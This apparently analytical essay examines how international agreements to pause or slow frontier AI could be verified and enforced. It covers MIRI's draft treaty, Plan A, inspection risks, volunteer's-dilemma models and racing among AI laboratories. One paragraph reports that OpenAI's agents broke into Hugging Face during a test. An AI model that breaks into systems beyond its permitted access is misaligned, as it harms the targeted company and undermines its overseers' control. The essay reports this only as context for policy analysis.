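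The treaty would constrain non-parties mainly by limiting what they can buy. In a post about states that stay outside, MIRI says members would refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines for making chips. Members would also monitor their own data centres for remote customers, to stop non-parties from renting the chips they cannot buy. A non-party's stock would gradually shrink as its existing chips wore out, whereas it stays constant in the calculation above.

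Other rules would require members to stop their citizens and firms from funding, hosting, teaching or equipping banned research anywhere, including abroad. Researchers who moved to a non-party to do such research would risk arrest. These rules address hosting and transfers from members to outsiders, but they cannot stop an outsider from giving its results to a member. That would have to be detected inside the member's territory.

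Members would monitor non-parties by pooling intelligence and rewarding whistleblowers. MIRI acknowledges that this is expensive even if a non-party turns out to be harmless, and that the cost may discourage small states from joining while there are few members. Going by Gan's numbers, larger states could have the same problem. Deterring the rival over 12 months and an equally tempted third state over nine months takes a total of 0.075 findings a month, but the two countries in the example would pay for only 0.056.

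If a state outside the agreement moved towards superintelligence, the members could impose sanctions, then interfere with its computers, and finally seize or disable its hardware. MIRI is blunter in a companion post on secret projects, where it imagines the members warning other countries to accept monitoring or risk having their AI infrastructure destroyed, even if those countries would treat its destruction as grounds for war.

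The precedents MIRI cites for this, sanctions against North Korea and repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, had mixed results. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. Sabotage delayed Iran, and a delay might be enough in a temporary pause. The draft accepts that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has not stopped a few states from getting nuclear weapons, but argues that a treaty on superintelligence could not allow even one exception.

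*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, describes a deal between Washington and Beijing that other countries join later as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to AI models and a share of the wealth these produce. Alexander writes that including them "isn't strictly necessary", because only the US and China can do much with AI.

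That confidence rests on control of the chip supply. The factories that make advanced chips are in the United States, China or countries that Alexander expects to go along with them, and the two governments would audit every chip as it left the factory. The project estimates that they could also trace 98.5% of existing chips.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which presents the plan through its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives other states a larger part. The agreement would eventually cover every country with a major AI programme or a piece of the chip supply chain. Some new data centres would be built in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's newest computers there without attacking its homeland. A host country would have many advanced chips within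 its borders, so its loyalty would matter much more than an observer's usually does.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A treats Taiwan and other third parties as side issues when the whole problem depends on them. He also notes that the plan needs declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years, although much of the monitoring technology does not yet exist. His point about Taiwan seems right, because two governments can inspect every chip factory only if the states that have the factories agree or have no choice. The MIRI draft at least proposes a solution, in which Taiwan would accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

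*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways governments could verify compliance with limits on AI research, "especially within signatory countries". Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as resident auditors and automated reviews of their code, and five apply to declared chips. Two of these 17, monitoring chip factories and monitoring chip-design software, could also reveal what an outsider was ordering. The other 15 need the cooperation of whoever is being checked.

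Another eight mechanisms are meant to detect covert projects, but some, such as international search warrants, also need a cooperative government. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows short-notice inspections that a member cannot refuse, but no state has ever requested one, and the right does not extend to non-members. The options left against a non-party are whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and sting operations, plus three measures to stop capable models, algorithms and data from spreading. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find covert projects in any case, and both still work against non-parties.

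Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss only China and the United States, the two largest powers, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum paper published in November whose abstract mentions no other country. They ask how the two could turn shared safety goals into claims that each can check. They describe three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and add that finding practical arrangements both countries accept will take further research, testing and engagement with public authorities and industry.

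The War on the Rocks proposal for mutual warning also covers only these two states. It describes this as a simplification and acknowledges that a real system would need cooperation from other states that host relevant assets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a proposal for an international AI agency, is closer to MIRI's approach. It would bar any state without certified regulation of advanced AI from importing advanced chips.

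| Proposal | Who it binds | How it treats other states | What it can do to non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | United States and China first, then nearly all states | expects them to join | withhold chips, gather intelligence, impose sanctions, disable or destroy hardware |
| Plan A (*Introducing Plan A*) | United States and China | observers with little or no vote | control the supply of chips |
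| 28 mechanisms (Scher) | signatories of a treaty like MIRI's | focuses on signatories | find covert projects, limit the spread of models and methods |
| *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih and colleagues) | United States and China | none mentioned in the abstract | – |

Of these four, only the MIRI draft sets out what members would do to a state that refuses to join. Deciding how members would share that work and who would act first is a separate problem.

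### Does a small programme matter?

Whether Alexander is right that other countries cannot do much with AI depends on how much computing power dangerous work requires. A small state outside the agreement can be ignored if that work takes huge data centres, but cutting off its chip supply will not stop it if a few hundred chips are enough.

The first argument for ignoring small programmes is that they would have too few chips to advance quickly. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a country secretly using 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Catching up with a leader that has stopped would be quicker. By the formula for a frozen stock, 1.5% of the leader's chips would close a six-month gap in about three and a half years, which is still far longer than the windows discussed so far.

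Testing ideas also takes chips. Scher cites industry researchers who report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and a 2025 study that found the benefits of several of the most important advances varied with scale. A small laboratory might therefore be unable to tell that it had a good idea. One contributor to the forum discussion *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that designs that suddenly achieve much more with far less computing power have been rare, and that a pause gives no particular reason to expect more of them. Skilled people are scarce too. MIRI's post on secret projects guesses that losing the best 500 researchers would slow progress in algorithms to about a third of its present rate.

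The estimates of how many chips would escape monitoring are much less reassuring. The same post gives a guess of between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. If the American stock kept doubling every six months, it would have reached about 4.4 million by October 2026. With 500,000 hidden chips, a programme six months behind would catch up in about 15 months, even if it added no more. With 10,000, it would need almost nine years. This is one of the most important estimates in the debate, but the post's author says that nobody knows the true number.

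Even the low figure is enough for a good deal of training. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. At full speed, 10,000 H100s could do that in five days. A run a hundred times larger would take 15 months.

Developing new AI methods may take very few chips. Scher reports a study of the advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had made about half of those advances with less computing power than eight H100s. About two-thirds needed less than 16, the cluster size at which monitoring would start under the MIRI draft. MIRI concludes that chip controls alone would block only about a third of such research. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all the clusters of eight chips in the world.

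Followers also benefit from work that others publish or fail to protect. Any state can download open models a few months behind the frontier, and no treaty can undo their release. Scher doubts that AI companies could keep their models safe from a well-resourced government. Khan's career shows that one employee with access to the right drawings can be enough to leak a technology. If AI systems learn to do most AI research, a state outside the agreement will no longer need to attract experts, only to have a capable model and unmonitored chips to run it on.

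Under Plan A, AI research would be public so that neither side could hide a breakthrough. In the debate after AI Futures Project announced *AI 2040*, one critic warned that researchers might publish a method so efficient that it could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and called for strict limits on sharing such work. The opposing view was that secrecy would give sole access to Washington and Beijing, which have the most chips to hide and could both run the method in hidden programmes. Publication, however, would also give the method to every state outside the agreement. Alexander lists cheaper training among the plan's main risks. He writes that agreements that do not rely on trust become impossible once academic computers can train a dangerous model.

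Neither side has settled how much research depends on large experiments, and Scher notes that published estimates disagree. The evidence is easier to reconcile if finding a method is considered separately from using it. A small programme can probably find useful methods but probably cannot use them to build a frontier model for years. It could, however, give a method to someone who has the chips.

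If a non-party with 16 chips found a way to halve the computing power that AI research requires and gave it to the leader's main rival, the effect would be the same as doubling the rival's chips. The rival would catch up in 10 months instead of 12, even though the non-party had never trained a large model. Under one of Scher's mechanisms, inspectors review the code for training runs and look for unfamiliar methods, but they could catch this one only if the rival used it on chips they can see.

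## Detecting and answering a violation when several states share the task

Additional states may cheat or help a cheater, but those that keep to an agreement can also help enforce it, since each has its own intelligence service and perhaps its own means of punishing a cheater. In Gan's two-country example, a rival complies if there is at least a 32% chance that the other side would find its covert programme in time and respond. Several states working together are more likely than one to find the programme, but they may be less likely to respond, because each can hope that another will take on the burden.

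### What extra watchers add

If three states search independently and each has a 32% chance of finding a covert programme within the response window, the chance that at least one finds it is 69% (1 − 0.68³). Sharing the work also makes stricter standards affordable. Keeping a cheater's chance of success below 10% over 12 months takes a detection rate of 0.19 a month, but the countries in Gan's analysis will each pay for only 0.056. Four countries that watched independently and each paid for that much would together reach 0.22, which is enough to meet the standard.

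These gains shrink if the watchers rely on the same sources. Allies may buy images from the same satellite company, and two intelligence services may unknowingly pay the same informant. If a share *s* of each state's findings comes from a source they all use, *n* watchers are equivalent to only 1 + (n − 1)(1 − s) independent ones. For example, if half of each state's findings come from the shared source, three watchers are equivalent to two independent ones.

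| Watchers | No shared sources | Half of findings from a shared source | Four-fifths from a shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 54% | 44% | 37% |
| 3 | 69% | 54% | 42% |
| 5 | 85% | 69% | 50% |

Watchers with separate sources can still all miss the same programme, because the cheater chooses where to hide it. Suppose half of all cheaters hide their programmes badly, so that each watcher finds 64% of those, and the other half hide theirs so well that no watcher finds them. Each watcher still finds 32% of all the programmes, but three watchers together find only 48%, and no number of watchers can find more than 50%. A cheater that knows which hiding places are safe will use one, and extra watchers will not make it more likely to be caught.

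Adding a new method of checking may therefore help more than having another state use an existing one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six "largely independent" layers of verification for AI work that uses thousands of chips. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheater could get around the technical layers until researchers solve several open problems, while the other three need little preparation.

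Whistleblowing and interviews both depend on the cheater's accomplices. Whistleblowing works less well if the accomplices are few and loyal, and interviews work less well if they lie convincingly. A small, carefully chosen team would weaken both layers at once, so the six layers probably provide less protection than six independent ones would.

States also keep some of their findings secret. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that governments often want to reveal another state's violation but hold back to protect their sources and methods. The United States kept quiet about what it knew of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, although officials recognised that publicity would help other countries act against it. If each of three watchers passes on a finding only half the time, each has a 52% chance of learning about a hidden programme in time, compared with 69%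 if they share every finding.

Adding watchers raises the chance of a false alarm as well as the chance of a true finding. If each of three watchers has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm within the window, the chance of at least one is 14%. The parties could require two watchers to confirm a finding before anyone acts, which would cut the chance of a false alarm to less than 1%. But it would also cut the chance of a confirmed true finding to 24%, which is lower than the 32% for one watcher on its own and too low to deter Gan's follower.

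When every state can use a finding, each has a reason to let the others do the searching. The two countries in Gan's paper avoid this because both pay for monitoring in advance. Suppose instead that three states each promise enough monitoring to produce 0.011 findings a month. Together, this would just deter a rival over 12 months. If one state quietly stops monitoring, the chance of detection falls to about 23% and cheating becomes worthwhile again.

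### How inspections endanger the state that allows them

Satellites and spies cannot detect everything, so some monitoring requires a state to let inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the risk of doing so is the main reason states seldom agree to limit arms. In their model, one state might arm and another wants assurance that it will not. If the first state opens itself to monitoring, secret arming becomes easier to detect, but inspectors may also learn things that would help their own government in a war or an arms race.

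For a deal to be possible, monitoring must be good enough that the inspected state would rather comply than arm in secret. It must also reveal little enough that the inspecting state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. If assurance requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible, even though both states would save money by making one. If inspections reveal nothing except compliance, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat.

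Gan's model leaves this danger out, since its monitoring cost covers only resources. We can add it by assuming that each foreign government that receives inspection results adds 9 to the cost of each unit of monitoring intensity, which is 27 for resources alone. The 9 is arbitrary, but the calculation illustrates how the danger grows with the number of recipients. The critical window rises from 6.9 months to 9.2 if one foreign government receives the results, 11.5 if two do and 13.8 if three do. An agreement with a 12-month window could then survive two foreign recipients but not three.

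When *n* states all inspect one another, there are *n*(*n* − 1) pairs of inspector and host. With a common inspectorate, there would be only *n*. The last column below is based on an assumed 10% chance that each foreign inspection team steals something important from a given host.

| States | Relations if each inspects every other | Relations with a common inspectorate | Chance that a host loses an important secret to at least one foreign team |
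|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 19% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 61% |

Inspections can expose a state's weaknesses to its allies as well as its enemies. Between the world wars, France wanted intrusive inspections of air and land forces so that it could be sure Germany was weak. Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. According to documents cited by Coe and Vaynman, British officials feared that if France saw this, it would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against a German attack. The United States worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. Each additional inspecting state created a different risk, and better relations with France would not have removed Britain's.

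If a treaty gives every inspector the same access, that access must be enough for the most anxious inspector and safe to give the most dangerous one. Suppose a state has three inspectors. The first needs at least a 32% chance of detecting a violation, and the state can safely allow it up to 60%. The range for the second is 50% to 55%, and for the third it is 20% to 40%. Separate arrangements would work, but a single standard is impossible because it would have to be at least 50% and at most 40%. Separate arrangements would also fail if the first inspector passed what it saw to the third.

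Better technology does not always help, because the same tools can make both inspection and espionage more effective, as Vaynman points out in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). War on the Rocks applies this to AI. Even reports that state only that a data centre has stayed within its limits might, as a series, reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store them and analyse them later with better systems. Sending the reports to five recipients instead of one would create five archives that might someday reveal sensitive information.

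The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can limit what inspectors learn. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. American negotiators instead devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving one Soviet factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of other missiles made there. A comparable device for AI would report only whether a chip had done forbidden work. Sharing its reports with more recipients would then do little harm, but according to War on the Rocks, it is unproven that such a filter could withstand a determined state.

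### Bilateral inspection or a common inspectorate

Under their Cold War agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union each checked the other's compliance. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Soviet objections to on-site inspections had blocked earlier agreements, so those of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence. Treaties with many members have usually created a separate organisation to check compliance, such as the IAEA for nuclear material. Its inspectors work for the organisation and report on compliance, whereas an inspector sent by a rival government reports everything to that government.

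Coe and Vaynman see a third-party inspector as one way to escape the conflict between openness and security, provided both sides trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret. UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched for Iraq's banned weapons in the 1990s, did not earn that trust. Its inspectors came from many countries, but the CIA placed people on its teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with Iraqis who were plotting a coup.

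The inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also his homes. They needed to question the office that had concealed the weapons programmes, which also ran his personal security. Iraq obstructed these inspections most, and American officials took that as evidence that it had weapons to hide, though by then it had none. The shared inspectorate's leak benefited one powerful member at the expense of the inspected state, and its multinational membership did not prevent this.

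A common inspectorate also puts everyone's secrets in one place, so a rival that penetrated it could learn about all the members at once. A government that bribed or intimidated the inspectorate could get it to suppress findings that separate inspectors would have reported. If three states funded it jointly and it produced three times as many findings as one state, it would have the same 69% chance of detecting a violation as three states watching independently. A 10% chance that it had been corrupted would lower that to 62%.

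But an inspectorate can help states pool what they know. Carnegie and Carson argue that a properly equipped international organisation can analyse secret intelligence and act on it without spreading it widely. A state that would never publish a satellite image might show it to a few officials, who could then ask for access to the site. The state would have to trust those officials to keep the secret, and Iraq had difficulty trusting UNSCOM in this way.

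Most proposals for AI combine a joint verification body with national monitoring. In War on the Rocks' reference case, a jointly governed secretariat compares records of chip use with inventories and requests access when they do not match. Scher and colleagues would have a technical body coordinate verification for the whole coalition, while the United States and China kept their own independent efforts. This arrangement seems better when two members are much stronger than the rest, because neither has to trust an inspectorate with its survival, and smaller members get findings they could not afford to collect. But the two strongest states, which have the most to hide, would still be inspecting each other, so the security problem remains for them.

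### Who responds

Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) describes a game in which one player can take on a cost to provide something that benefits everyone. Each would rather someone else did it, but if nobody does, they all lose. Sanctions against a cheating state can pose the same problem if one country's sanctions are enough to stop the cheating.

A state that acts gets 1 − c for certain. A state that holds back gets 1 unless all the others hold back too. If every state holds back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 1 − q^(n−1) when there are *n* states. In the equilibrium in which all states behave alike, the two options are worth the same, so q = c^(1/(n−1)). The chance that nobody acts is then

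q^n = c^(n/(n−1)).

The figures below assume a cost of half the benefit. The last column applies them to Gan's example, where a cheater must have at least a 32% chance of being found and answered. If a response is not certain, inspectors have to find the programme more often.

| States that could respond | Chance that each acts | Chance that nobody acts | Findings a month to deter over 12 months |
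|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.032 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.046 |
| 3 | 29% | 35% | 0.056 |
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 0.066 |

With three possible responders, the required rate is already slightly above the most that Gan's countries will pay. Each state also gets only 0.5 on average, the same as it would get by always acting alone.

The cost of acting matters more than the number of states. With two states, the chance that nobody acts is *c*², where *c* is the cost of acting as a share of the benefit, and it rises toward *c* as the number of states grows. If acting costs a tenth of the benefit, the chance of inaction is 1% with two states and at most 10% with any number. If it costs four-fifths, the chance is 64% with two and up to 80% with many. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* concludes from this that raising the damage from inaction makes it more likely that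 somebody will act.

A state that controls the chip supply may lose little by refusing to sell to a cheater. Destroying a nuclear power's data centre, however, could start a war. If that risk means an attack would do each state more harm than good, none will attack, however many could.

The formula is also too pessimistic in some cases. In experiments, individuals tend to help less as a group grows, but the groups fail less often than the formula predicts. *Let George Do It* mentions that some large groups have overcome the problem. The basic game also leaves out states' ability to talk to one another, agree whose turn it is and remember who did nothing last time.

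The formula ignores differences between states. Suppose state A would lose 0.2 by acting and state B would lose 0.5. If both behaved randomly as described above, A would act 50% of the time and B 80% of the time, because each has to make the other indifferent between acting and waiting. It seems implausible that the state that loses less by acting would act less often. A more natural outcome, also an equilibrium, is that A always acts and B relies on it. Israel, which had more to fear from a Syrian bomb than most countries did, destroyed the reactor at Al Kibar without waiting for a joint response. The presence of other states does no harm when one state has the means to act and will clearly do so anyway.

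Free-riding is a smaller problem for the threat to restart in Gan's game than for sanctions. A leader that restarts its own AI programme mainly helps itself, so it has little reason to leave the job to others. In the three-country example with a 40% race risk, a compliant country gained by restarting alone, and the other compliant country then had a reason to join.

States can also commit in advance to respond together. If three states split a cost of 0.5 equally, each gets 0.83, instead of the 0.5 it would get by responding alone. A rule that nobody acts unless everyone does removes the incentive to free-ride, because each state knows that staying out would stop the response. But it gives every member a veto. If each state keeps its promise 90% of the time, all three act together 73% of the time, and a group of five does so only 59% of the time. Letting any three of the five go ahead raises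 the chance of a response to 99%, but each member can again hope to be one of the two that stay out.

The draft by Scher and colleagues keeps its council small to limit the number of vetoes, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, to guard against abuse. Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict, and time spent on approvals leaves less time to respond. War on the Rocks suggests that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what will follow, which would leave less to argue about after a finding.

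### What theories of cooperation say about large groups

Gan cites Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, political scientists who argued in 1985 that rivals cooperate more easily when they share a large stake, expect a long future together and are few in number. In a large group, it is harder to identify a cheater and to punish it without punishing everyone else, and each member has less reason to do either. Each available response to AI cheating has one of these problems. A restart is in the leader's own interest but punishes every member, while sanctions can target the cheater but tempt others to free-ride. Kenneth Oye added the same year that larger groups find it harder to negotiate and gather information, and that splitting them into smaller ones can help.

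In 1987, Jonathan Bendor and Dilip Mookherjee used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with many players to study monitoring in large groups. If everyone can see exactly what each member does, members can sustain cooperation by withdrawing their own when somebody cheats. When monitoring is imperfect, this works much less well, and central rewards and punishments become more valuable. Bendor and Mookherjee found that a hierarchy combining reciprocity within small units and incentives from the centre can do better still.

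When members can see only their total chip use, cheating is harder to detect in a larger group. Suppose each country uses 100 units of chips, a cheater secretly uses 20 more, and the others can estimate the total to within a standard error of 5%. With two countries, the cheating adds 10% to the total, or two standard errors, which might well raise suspicion. With five countries it adds 4%, and with ten it adds 2%, less than half a standard error. If inspectors can count each country's chips separately, the number of countries doesn't affect this calculation.

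The economist George Stigler described a similar problem among firms in 1964. When firms agree to keep prices high, each is tempted to secretly cut prices for some buyers, and its rivals usually have to infer this from the customers they lose. A rival will notice if a cheater takes 10% of all sales from it, but if the cheater takes the same amount from ten rivals, each loses only 1%, which could be an ordinary fluctuation. Stigler pointed out that cheating is easy to detect when a government opens sealed bids in public, since everyone sees who offered what.

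The comparison between cartels and states fails in several ways. A price cut is only worth making if it attracts customers, so it shows up in rivals' sales, while a hidden AI programme may not affect anyone until it succeeds. States can ask for inspectors, but cartels cannot because they are usually illegal. A firm also risks less by giving its rivals accurate sales figures than a state does by opening its military research to its rivals.

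The biggest difference between cartels and states that agree to limit AI is that firms can usually recover from being cheated. They lose some sales, notice the price cut and start a price war, and most of them stay in business. The threat of punishment works because the cheated firms are still there to carry it out. If a successful breakout gave one state lasting control, the others could not punish it afterwards, so theories of cartels would apply only to cheating that they discovered in time. The comparison is closer for smaller violations that leave everyone able to respond.

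### When extra states make verification easier or harder

Whether another state helps depends on how much it raises the chance of finding a programme and how much it lowers the chance that somebody acts. We can compare these effects by multiplying the two chances. The table gives the product for states that each have a 32% chance of detection and face a volunteer's dilemma in which the burden of acting is half the benefit. In Gan's example, the product must be at least 32% to deter a cheater.

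| States that watch and can respond | No shared sources | Half of findings from a shared source | Four-fifths from a shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 40% | 33% | 28% |
| 3 | 44% | 35% | 27% |
| 5 | 50% | 40% | 29% |

Extra watchers with their own sources therefore make the verification requirement less strict, even if they free-ride on the response, but watchers that share most of their sources make it stricter, because they find little that the others miss and each waits for another to act. If the states could make a binding promise to respond, the percentages in the earlier table of watchers would apply, and every extra watcher with any sources of its own would help.

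These results hold the cheater's temptation fixed, so they apply to an extra state that watches but is too far behind to compete. In the three-country example, a third country of equal strength raised the required chance of detecting and answering a violation from 32% to 50%. Two independent watchers that are sure to respond would just meet that requirement, with a 54% chance. If they free-ride, they reach only 40%, which is too low. Adding a near-peer therefore usually makes the verification requirement harder to meet, unless the near-peer shares its findings and commits to a response. If it also insists on sending its own inspectors, the loss of security may cancel any remaining gain.

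An uncertain response is a bigger problem for a government that wants a low chance of successful cheating. If there is a 25% chance that nobody acts on a finding, a cheater succeeds at least 25% of the time, however good the monitoring is. A government that wants to keep the chance of successful cheating to 10% then cannot do so by adding inspectors. It would do better to work on securing a firm promise to respond, or on keeping its ability to respond alone.

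## Rival firms within one country

A government that wants to restart AI development in response to foreign cheating has to rely mostly on private firms, because they own the laboratories. Those firms also compete with one another, and each has much less time to spare than the country does.

In the 2026 measurements, American models were about six and a half months ahead of Chinese ones, and a Chinese follower would need about 12 months to overtake an American leader that had halted. Google and Anthropic, however, were only about three months behind OpenAI in May. If OpenAI alone halted, a domestic rival three months behind with as much computing power would catch up in 2.6 months, according to Gan's formula for followers without diffusion. A rival three weeks behind would need slightly less than three weeks.

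The US government might not mind if Google overtakes OpenAI, because the United States would still be as far ahead of China as before. But OpenAI may lose customers, investors and staff. American firms can therefore use the country's lead to slow down only if they do so together. When Amodei wrote that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, he was describing what all of them could do under a common limit. A firm that slows down alone can do so by no more than its lead over the next firm.

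### What firms' own rules say about competitors

Several firms have published rules for handling dangerous models, and the two best-known sets both make exceptions for competition. In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models outgrew its safety measures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the company removed this commitment in version 3.0. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call that version the policy's most significant update yet.

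Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic kept the appendix in version 3.1, in force from 2 April, and describes the changes in that version as minor clarifications.

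The change was less abrupt than it looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an advocate of the new version writes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not hold to similar ones, but concedes that the company had let people believe it would pause unilaterally.

If OpenAI's three-month lead in May does not count as significant, a promise to pause when significantly ahead would seldom require any American firm to pause. Unlike a promise to pause if others do, it also gives rivals little reason to slow down, because it does not reward them for holding back.

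OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly.

The announcement would at least let rivals and governments know that the standard had dropped. But if every firm had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. If OpenAI had four rivals, each with an independent 10% chance of releasing an unsafe system in a given year, there would be a 34% chance that at least one would do so and give OpenAI grounds to adjust its own standard.

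In August 2026, OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and after it concluded that its new model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. So a leading firm can stop some work without waiting for its rivals, at least after an accident of its own.

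Safeguards can slow research without halting it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at roughly 20%. Under Gan's rule that quadrupling computing power doubles research speed, a firm with this overhead on all its research would advance about 9% more slowly, losing about a month each year. The actual loss should be smaller, because the monitoring is mandatory only for the most capable training runs.

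### The pledges of 2026

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing frontier development. In September, Amodei argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a slowdown that would give safety research and institutions time to catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk among the executives who supported him, and cites critics who warn that government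 intervention could mainly protect the largest firms.

Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination between firms on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither pledge limits how fast a firm may develop AI.

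On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord describes four layers of control at each company: internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee.

The accord does not bind the companies to any of this. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks. By law, CFIUS's agreements with companies to reduce those risks must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, by contrast, the companies only "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and the firmer word "will" appears once, in their promise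 to meet regularly about safety standards.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) still describes the accord as voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on speed. The companies had left open turning the four layers into law, but that would only make the audits compulsory. Even the meetings carry some legal risk, because competitors that set standards together may face antitrust complaints. A government speed limit would be easier to defend than one the firms negotiated.

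### Why laboratories race

Gan's November paper models several equal laboratories in one country during a takeoff, the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses 5% of its computing power for safety and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the business of all of them. If none occurs, every laboratory keeps a business of some value and one wins an extra prize, such as market leadership.

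A head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning the prize. In the main example, each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5. A laboratory three months ahead of two rivals that are level with each other would win 39% of the time, compared with 33% if all three were level.

Delay makes a catastrophe less likely, because safety knowledge has time to build up. Let V be the cut in total hazard from one more month of delay. A laboratory will accept that month only if

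V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three laboratories, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

Under a common rule, the threshold is only r, or 0.25% a month. No laboratory gains a head start if all of them slow down equally, so the κ term disappears. The factor N also disappears, because it comes from each laboratory controlling only a third of the industry's hazard while keeping the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival.

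| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three laboratories, prize independent of speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

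Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, then chose κ so that three laboratories would spend half of their computing power on research. The model calculates the other rows from these inputs. If the chance of catastrophe in the race is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, which removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three laboratories spend half of their computing power on research.

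The 69 months are also close to a pause. At 0.06% of computing power, the laboratories do almost no capability research, and they eventually get there because their stock of chips keeps doubling. A country with a foreign rival could not safely take that long. The 12 months in the last row are closer to what it could safely take, since the Chinese follower also needs 12 months to catch up. The rule in that row cuts the chance of catastrophe by 28 points, compared with 69 points for the unrestricted rule. A country's lead over foreign rivals therefore limits how much its firms can gain from slowing down together.

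### Adding laboratories, and slowing only one

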